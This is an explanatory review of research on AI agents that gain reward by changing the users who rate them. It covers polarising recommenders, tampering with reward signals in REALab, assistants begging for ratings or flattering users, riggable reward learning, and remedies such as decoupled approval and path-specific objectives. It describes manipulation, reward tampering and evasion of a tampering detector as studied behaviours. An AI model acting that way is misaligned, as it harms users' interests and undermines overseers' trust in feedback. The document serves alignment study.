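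Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. It then showed mostly right-wing posts for about a quarter, although these got few clicks, and mostly left-wing posts for the rest. Right-wing users got the reverse. For centrists, whose tastes the simulated posts couldn't change, it largely recommended what they already liked. The same phases appeared with left- and right-wing users whose click rates had not occurred in training.

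The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation and chose basic Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network versions that companies use have no such guarantee. The experiment therefore shows that tampering can be the best policy and that a sufficiently thorough learner will find it, but not that a commercial recommender would.

A cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with the source that had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training led to tampering even though a policy that didn't aim at it would have done about as well. But about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender also polarised its users, which weakens the comparison.

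Most proposed remedies for agents that interfere with their own reward function don't help here, because the recommender changes the user instead. A click still earns the point the developer intended. Several of the remedies also assume that whatever the agent might tamper with has no effect on what it observes, but a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on what users want. One remedy that could work is to freeze a model of the user's preferences and reward the clicks it predicts. But someone who became interested in politics independently would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

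### Which self should judge

Even a developer who knew exactly how people change would still have to decide what the agent should maximise. Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob scores this as −100, but it turns him into a believer, and believers score it as +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories at each of $H$ steps earns a total of

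$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

An agent that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. If only his final preferences count, converting him is the better choice even over a single step. If only his initial preferences count, the result depends on what he believes at the start. If he is already a believer, the agent will keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind.

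Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The numbers could also describe a patient who dreads exercise and later values it. The developer therefore can't dismiss the believer's opinion on the basis of the mathematics alone, which doesn't determine whether to trust a person's earlier or later judgement.

They compare eight objectives:

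| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current self at each step | Rewards making later selves easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self | Permits any influence that the last self approves of |
| Initial reward | The first self | Can lock in old preferences or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the agent | Gives no credit for improving on those selves, and can still reward influence |
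| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, but the person must change exactly as they would have without the agent | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current self, one step ahead | Still rewards some influence, such as clickbait, and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer picks | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
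| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Many existing systems resemble one of the first two. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning add up clicks as users make them, which is close to real-time reward. Developers usually train chatbots on judgements people make after reading the answers, which is closer to final reward because the answers may already have influenced the people judging them.

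An agent can change what people want even when it serves their initial selves, the option that sounds safest because the agent seems to gain nothing by changing anyone. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike the life if he had it. To satisfy that ambition, an agent that serves his initial self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although his later self no longer wants it and scores every step as −10.

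The researchers propose the last objective in the table themselves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become would score it at least as highly as having no agent. Among these policies, the agent must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This allows the agent to change people if all their possible selves are content with the result.

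In the student's case, this rule allows the assistant to recommend only the mixture of sessions that the student would have chosen without it. Suppose that mixture is half easy sessions and half hard ones. The starting self would rate it 3.9 on average, and the self that has come to like hard sessions would rate it 4.2. Any plan with more easy sessions scores below 4.2 with the second self, and any plan with more hard ones scores below 3.9 with the first, so the rule excludes both.

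That is a serious limitation for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve.

### How far ahead the agent looks

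An incentive to change people affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent learns to act on it during training. This depends partly on the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. Some researchers had recommended short horizons to prevent influence, while others had found cases where longer horizons helped. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

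A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an agent can't learn a ten-step strategy from rewards that stop after five steps. It also gives the agent time to make up for reward it gives up early. In the example with click rates that rise by a tenth, showing an opposing post increases total clicks only if at least nine recommendations remain. But a longer horizon can also include harm that happens after a shorter one ends. Clickbait gets clicks right away but later makes users trust the recommender less, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

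Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible selves and can't return to the first after becoming the second. An agent that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change if it can earn a higher long-run average reward afterwards than it ever could without the change. This holds however much reward the agent loses at first, because a long enough horizon gives it time to make up the loss.

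Shortening the assistant's planning horizon doesn't help the student. On the first evening the student rates easy sessions 4.6 and hard ones 3.2, so a myopic assistant recommends easy sessions and changes the student just as much as a far-sighted one. A longer horizon could help if the student came to rate hard sessions 5.0. Hard sessions would then earn 1.4 fewer stars than easy ones in the first month and 0.1 more in each later month, so an assistant that planned more than 15 months ahead would recommend hard sessions.

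Training can also reinforce a strategy only after the agent has tried it, so influence is much easier to discover when it increases reward gradually. In the political example, a single right-wing post at the start raises the expected total from 12 clicks to about 12.9, so a recommender can find the full strategy through small improvements. If users changed only after seven opposing posts in a row, a recommender choosing at random among the three sources would start with that sequence for only about one user in 2,200.

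Delay also makes it harder for an agent to learn to change people's tastes. When it changes someone's tastes, its ratings improve only slightly over weeks, and everything else that happens to the person affects those ratings too. The agent therefore needs far more data to detect this benefit than to learn that a compliment gets a thumbs-up. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, so it receives little direct reward for changes that take months. But a company that compares versions over months could unintentionally supply that reward.

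### Selection among short-sighted agents

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show how this can happen. *Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes its own inputs. For example, a news service might drive away the readers whose clicks it can't predict. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner would behave as if the incentive weren't there, even with ample capacity and training, and *revealed* otherwise. A learner may still fail to *pursue* a revealed incentive, perhaps because it has had too little training.

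To find out which learning methods reveal the incentive, they designed a small game that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that cares only about the immediate reward should therefore always defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did. Cooperation would suggest that the training was rewarding the agent for giving up reward now to get more later.

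Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many agents learn in parallel and the system regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but agents that happened to cooperate did better in these comparisons, so the system copied them. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the agents often learned to cooperate. Selection had restored the long-term incentive that the researchers had removed from each agent's own learning.

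A company could do the same with study assistants by training several versions on each evening's rating alone, giving each version its own group of students, and keeping the one with the highest ratings after a month. By then, a version that recommends easy sessions would be getting 4.9 and one that recommends hard sessions 4.4. The company would keep the version that had made its students easiest to please, even though no version had planned beyond a single evening.

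A myopic agent sometimes fails the test even without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with $\gamma = 0$ kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, or defected after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperating could therefore look about as good as defecting. Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave short-sightedly.

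The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in whatever topics it shows them, and more loyal if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Part of the extra change came from higher accuracy. But even at the same accuracy, population-based training changed interests more once the recommender was right more than 60% of the time. Below 60%, it changed them less, presumably because weak recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive to change readers' interests.

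As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if an agent invests in the future, a competitor gets the benefit. For the study assistants, this would mean giving each version different students every evening. Swapping nearly eliminated cooperation in the game, though small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

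### Turner's objection

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent doesn't necessarily want reward just because training favours actions that raise it. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training will probably strengthen the parts of the robot's network used to recognise rubbish and carry it to bins. The robot may later discover that the button delivers the reward, but its training has given it no reason to press the button itself.

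Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will be reward optimisers. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but they don't mainly care about spreading their genes. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that these theorems don't apply to real agents, because real agents can't try everything.

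User tampering can do harm even if this objection is right. Training can reinforce easy recommendations, and those recommendations can change the student, whether or not the assistant represents ratings as a goal. But whether it has that goal affects how it will act in a new situation. An assistant that has only learned to recommend easy sessions will keep recommending them, while one that pursues high ratings could look for other ways to make the student easier to please, including ways it never used in training.

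Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender isn't covered, because it uses Q-learning, which explicitly picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Turner also hadn't analysed agents that start out as language models, which have learned a good deal about rewards and ratings before reinforcement learning begins.

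In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will favour that approach. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might adopt the task as its aim early, while the task and the reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change that aim. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if there are always small differences between the reward and any other aim. For example, an agent trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

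Finnveden's point seems especially relevant to satisfaction scores. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, but a change in tone or emphasis could nearly always please a user slightly more. Training on ratings therefore keeps favouring policies that predict the rater well. It is still an open question whether this eventually produces an agent that pursues ratings as such, or only a large collection of habits that please people.

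### Evidence from real people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that algorithms designed to maximise clicks change users' preferences to make them more predictable. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called this a bold and surprising claim and asked what supported it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

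There is better evidence for the weaker claim that what a system shows people can affect them. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier studies in which content influenced people's behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter experiment, people thought slightly worse of their political opponents after reading posts selected by the engagement-based ranking. But evidence that a ranking affects its readers doesn't show that training favoured the ranking because of that effect, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting requires. So far, the evidence that a system can change people, gain reward from the change and learn to cause it for that reason comes from simulations.

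### Penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that developers estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The researchers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. The model infers each user's current preferences from these choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and predicts how those preferences will develop. A developer can then run the new recommender on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

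Deciding which changes are bad is harder, so the researchers define a few "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them with suspicion. In one safe shift, preferences stay as they were. In another, they change as they would if the recommender chose items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The new reward adds up how much users value the chosen items under their current preferences, their initial preferences and the "natural" preferences they would have with random recommendations.

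They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable in certain regions of preference space, which gave the recommender a reason to move them there. These are the average results when the recommenders trained on the simulated users directly:

| Value of chosen items under | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic, penalised | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
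| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so much that their new choices had no value by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might well consider too much. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so their higher totals show that the training worked but are weaker evidence that users were better off.

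A real developer wouldn't know how users' preferences change. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on a learned model of those changes, the penalised one still scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice the actual figure. It was therefore more reliable for comparing recommenders than for judging whether one was acceptable. Real users would be harder to model because their preferences also depend on beliefs about the world.

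A penalty for preference shifts also discourages good ones. After a month of easy sessions, the student rates them 4.9, which is 0.3 higher than they would have at the start. After a month of hard sessions, the student rates those 4.4, which is 1.2 higher than the 3.2 they would have given at the start. A penalty based on initial preferences is therefore four times as large for learning to enjoy difficult work as for losing interest in it.

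Another approach is to penalise the behaviour that a harmful change produces. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) combines two modules. One earns a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when they reject it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when a session runs long. When the modules trained separately, many simulated users eventually left the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users alternated between the platform and healthier activities, and addiction-like behaviour fell substantially. This approach requires the developer to know in advance what harmful use looks like, which is easier for very long sessions than for a gradual change in someone's politics.

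### Ignoring reward that comes through the person

A penalty gives the agent a reason to keep people as they are. The method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) is instead meant to give the agent no reason either to change people or to keep them the same. The paper calls part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and deliberate action could easily damage it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method removes the path through the delicate part from the causal influence diagram and trains the agent on the remaining reward.

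In practice, the developer calculates each action's reward as if the person had changed only as they would have under some default action. If $\bar\theta_t$ is the person's state in that case, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, \bar\theta_t, a_t)\right]$$

in place of the same sum with the actual $\theta_t$, and the calculation also uses $\bar\theta_t$ to predict how the rest of the environment will respond. The developer can obtain $\bar\theta_t$ by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how people normally change, or simply by keeping the person's present state fixed.

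Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 point and the short route 10, but someone is standing in the way on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

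They also applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate but their loyalty as something the recommender could fairly try to earn. All three ways of setting the default reduced the change in readers' interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before. Context swapping eventually changed interests more than ordinary training did, because it also made the recommender more accurate.

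The simulated readers' interests changed under every method, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed readers the same topics more often. Removing an agent's incentive to change a delicate part of its environment makes the agent safe only if that part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences in many directions.

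The student's tastes are not stable in this sense. If the assistant calculates its reward from the student's original ratings, an easy session in the second month earns 4.6 instead of 4.9, and the assistant gains nothing from having changed the student. But a hard session still earns only 3.2, so the assistant keeps recommending easy ones, and after a month the student still comes to rate hard sessions 2.5.

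The method also depends on knowing what would have happened to the person otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments alone can't isolate the reward through one path, because nobody can observe the same person both changed and unchanged. The developer needs a simulation or further assumptions about how people develop, and mistakes in either will affect what the agent learns. These mistakes don't restore the agent's incentive to change the person, as long as the assumed $\bar\theta_t$ doesn't depend on what the agent does.

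## Learning from feedback without rewarding influence over it

A path-specific objective needs a forecast of how a person would have developed without the agent. Other designs change how training uses feedback. In one, people judge an action the agent may not have carried out, so the action's effects can't easily raise its rating. In another, the agent treats a rating only as evidence of what the person wants, and a rating the agent engineered is poor evidence.

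### Judging an action the agent may not have taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a personal assistant that earns reward for its user's satisfaction and could earn more by making the user easier to satisfy. They call such interference with feedback *tampering*. In their model, the agent takes an action $a$ and also sends the person a *query* $k$, a possible action for the person to judge. If the person's true approval of $k$ in state $s$ is $\delta(s,k)$, the agent receives

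$$\tilde f = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'},$$

where $c_{s'}$ is the distortion in the state $s'$ that follows action $a$. The person is supposed to take long-term consequences into account when judging, so the agent can be myopic.

In ordinary training the query is the action itself, and an action that distorts the feedback gets the credit for the distortion. *Decoupled approval* draws $a$ and $k$ independently from the same policy and learns only about the query:

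$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s).$$

This is COACH's update with $k$ in place of $a$.

Suppose that the study assistant can give the student either an honest progress report, which deserves a rating of 1, or a gushing compliment, which deserves 0. The compliment puts the student in such a good mood that any rating they give next rises by 10. (Uesato and colleagues use the same numbers in their smallest example.) If the assistant currently gives compliments half the time, these are the average ratings it receives:

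| Action judged | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Compliment | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Decoupling spreads the distortion equally over both actions rather than removing it, so the report stays exactly 1 point ahead however often the assistant gives compliments. The distortion contributes $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)]$ to the expected update. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1.

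Independence at each step isn't enough for Q-learning. When the policy favours compliments, the assistant gives them and asks about them more often, so it learns about compliments mostly when ratings are inflated. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. In the small example, the corrected method preferred the right action at least 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none without decoupling.

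### Experiments with a movable reward

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional world, built at DeepMind, in which the agent can interfere with the process that delivers its reward. Most simulations don't allow this. The agent gets its feedback, either reward or approval, from the distance between two blocks on the floor, but it can push the blocks or carry them away.

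Uesato and colleagues tested several agents there. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and collecting this apple ended the attempt. The researchers counted an attempt as tampering if the blocks ever showed a value that differed from the true one by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Attempts with tampering | Average true score |
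|---|---|---|
| True reward, with no blocks involved | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The last two agents used policy gradients, the kind of update shown above. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The 6% tampering in the first row is accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

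Most of the fall in tampering came from replacing long-term reward with myopic approval. The myopic agent moved the blocks only when it came across them on its way to the apples. That is less reassuring for a chatbot, which in every conversation deals with the person who rates it. Kumar and colleagues likewise expect tampering to be harder to avoid when a task requires talking to the supervisor.

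The detector used for the failed penalty had caught an ordinary tampering agent in 98% of attempts, but an agent trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of attempts. A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs could fail in the same way. Decoupled approval worked even though the approver did not try to recognise tampering.

The approver was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and no people took part. The network answered at every one of roughly 100 million steps. People would answer far fewer queries and find them harder, because they would have to imagine what an action would have led to. Clicks and acceptances can't supply this kind of feedback, since users can't click on items they weren't shown.

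The guarantee also assumes that the distortion is the same for every query. A good mood may distort all ratings roughly equally, but a change of taste does not. After a month of easy sessions, the student in the earlier example rated easy sessions 0.3 higher and hard ones 0.7 lower, so asking about a session that didn't take place would still favour easy sessions. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the ratings of that same action, and they accept that many real settings will contain such actions.

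They suspect that decoupling still helps when such actions are rare. Suppose a compliment raises only the ratings of compliments, again by 10. If the assistant gives compliments with probability $q$, a query about compliments gets an average rating of $10q$, compared with 1 for the honest report. Decoupled training therefore discourages compliments if the assistant starts out giving them less than 10% of the time, whereas ordinary training would reinforce them from the first one.

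Even with no distortion, decoupled approval trains the assistant to do whatever the person approves of. If the student sincerely thinks that easy sessions teach more, the assistant will learn to recommend them.

### A rating as evidence about a goal

An *assistance game* changes the reward itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an earlier group had studied a similar model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Here $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the assistant's, and $\theta$ now stands for the goal. Chance fixes $\theta$ at the start, and only the person knows it. Both players want to maximise

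$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward they share at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step.

The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ depends on the goal. The assistant's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's actions. A rating is one of these actions, and it affects the assistant's reward only through what the assistant learns from it.

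Imagine two study assistants that each get five stars for a hard session. One earns the stars as reward. The other is playing an assistance game, and at first it thinks the student is equally likely to want skill or relaxation. Either assistant could also have begged for a good rating:

| | Chance of five stars if the student wants skill | Chance of five stars if the student wants relaxation |
|---|---|---|
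| Assistant doesn't beg | 60% | 20% |
| Assistant begs | 90% | 90% |

Begging raises the first assistant's chance of five stars from 40% to 90%, so training will teach it to beg. For the second assistant, five stars given without begging raise the probability that the student wants skill from 50% to $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 75\%$. Five stars given after begging leave it at 50%, because both kinds of student are then equally likely to give them.

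Begging also deprives the second assistant of useful information. Suppose a hard session is worth 4 points to a student who wants skill and 0 to one who wants relaxation, while an easy session is worth 1 and 3. If the two kinds of student are equally likely, either session is worth 2 points on average. An honest rating would let the assistant choose a next session with an expected value of 2.6, so begging lowers that expected value by 0.6 points.

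This protection depends on the assistant's model of the human. If that model left out the effect of begging on ratings, the assistant would also treat five stars after begging as evidence and wrongly arrive at 75%.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. The building area is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid with ten block types, including air, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

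PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. Most of the blocks an assistant places early in training are wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from acting on it. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

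Training the assistant also required a simulated person. Human models based on near-optimal building predicted real players poorly and finished houses much too fast, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The most useful human models combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. When paired with one of these models, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced its partner's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

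Sixteen people then each built a house four times, once alone, once with each of the two assistants, and once with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In one case, AssistanceZero built the walls too high, then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the player broke one. It used the broken block as information about the blueprint, whereas an agent rewarded for accepted recommendations could have treated it as a rejection.

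The experiment shows that an assistant can infer a complicated hidden goal, but it is weak evidence about manipulation. The training software had every blueprint, so it could reward the target directly, and nobody gave ratings for the assistant to game. The researchers also didn't compare this assistant with one trained on human ratings, because that method is hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

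They suggest how to extend the idea to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a written task, and a second model that can read the task would judge whether the conversation accomplished it. In programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user can't see, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user never notices. The chatbot would get no reward for fooling the simulated user, and hindsight feedback has the same aim. But the chatbot could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

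### When an agent can steer what it learns

An assistance game fixes the goal before the assistant acts, but in many systems the feedback they collect *determines* their reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent can gain by steering this learning process.

They imagine a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child with that goal, while being a doctor is worth 1 to a child with that one. What the child can do depends on what the parents would say:

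| Parents' answers | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, on banker or on doctor | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same answer |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the goal, but not in a predictable direction |
| The mother says banker, the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks its own goal |

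A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent only discovers them. If $\mu$ is a possible environment, $h$ the agent's history and $R$ a reward function, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same, on average, whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true.

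If an agent's learning process is riggable, the agent may choose an action that lowers its reward under every goal it could end up with. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child pursues. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

The agent may also avoid learning. In a small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked which career was right, but an agent that asked neither treated doctor and banker as equally likely to be right. It went straight for the banker's money, for an apparent reward of 4.9. Judged by the goal it would have learned by asking, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. A chatbot could do something similar by not asking for feedback from users who are likely to complain.

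An unriggable learning process can still reward an agent for influencing it. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program is rewarded when White wins or when Black wins, with the program then playing the side the toss picked. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. Each reward is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program gains from the swap because losing is much easier than winning.

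Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour can replace the note with its own. If it is told to maximise the reward function that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, replacing the note achieves nothing. Similarly, the study assistant can rig the ratings the student gives after a month of sessions, but not the ratings the student would have given without it. As with path-specific objectives, someone still has to work out what would have happened.

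Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who wants to be able to correct the agent's goal later therefore also gives the agent a way to influence it. Ruling out that influence requires getting the definition right in advance.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what people want

To treat feedback as evidence, an agent has to know how people's goals lead to their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. In their model, a *planner* $p$ turns a person's reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$, so that $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The agent sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

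A student who always chooses the easy session may want easy sessions and choose well, hate them and reliably choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and choose by reflex. More plausibly, the student wants to learn but gives in to temptation. All four explanations predict every choice perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner, or way of turning rewards into choices, that produces that behaviour from that reward function. They assume that the agent already knows the person's policy completely, so more observation can't help.

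Preferring the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, favours the wrong ones here. A program that describes the student's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to add that the student wants exactly that behaviour, or wants nothing. A realistic account has to describe the student's goals and biases separately, which takes a longer program. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, but it should hold for any reasonable language.

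The agent therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't come from observation. Kleinberg and colleagues made one when they assumed that what a user really wants is what the reflective system 2 prefers, not the impulsive system 1. The task isn't hopeless, since people often agree on when someone is being irrational and so must already share many such assumptions. But a developer has to choose them, because more click data can't supply them.

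### Testing a user for bias

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result for a more realistic user who makes systematic mistakes about outcomes. The user repeatedly chooses between options, each with a fixed probability of success, and learns from experience which is better, while an observer sees only the choices. At each step, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling.

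A user with a *static* bias perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$, whatever they already believe. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ then seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose hard sessions teach the student something 80% of the time and easy ones 30%. The student takes effort as a sign of failure, so they recognise only 30% of successful sessions as successful and think 80% of unsuccessful ones worked.

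| Session | Really works | Seems to the student to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 40% |
| Easy | 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 65% |

This student will come to prefer easy sessions. So will an unbiased student for whom hard sessions really work 40% of the time and easy ones 65%. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two students start with the same beliefs, any sequence of choices, of any length, is as likely to come from one as from the other. An assistant that sees only choices can therefore do no better than guess which student it is helping, yet it should recommend hard sessions to the biased student and easy ones to the other. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user were right 50% of the time.

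An observer who could also see the true outcomes soon identified the biased users. A study assistant with access to quiz results could therefore tell whether a student's feedback is biased, at least where the quiz measures what the student wants.

Biechy and colleagues also study *confirmation bias*, in which the more a user believes in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on a worse option forever. The observer can expose this bias by forcing the user's favourite option to fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it.

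In one simulation with two equally common kinds of user, an observer could classify about 95% of users correctly after 16 rounds when it could dictate their choices, and after 27 when they chose freely. The guaranteed upper limit was 260 rounds.

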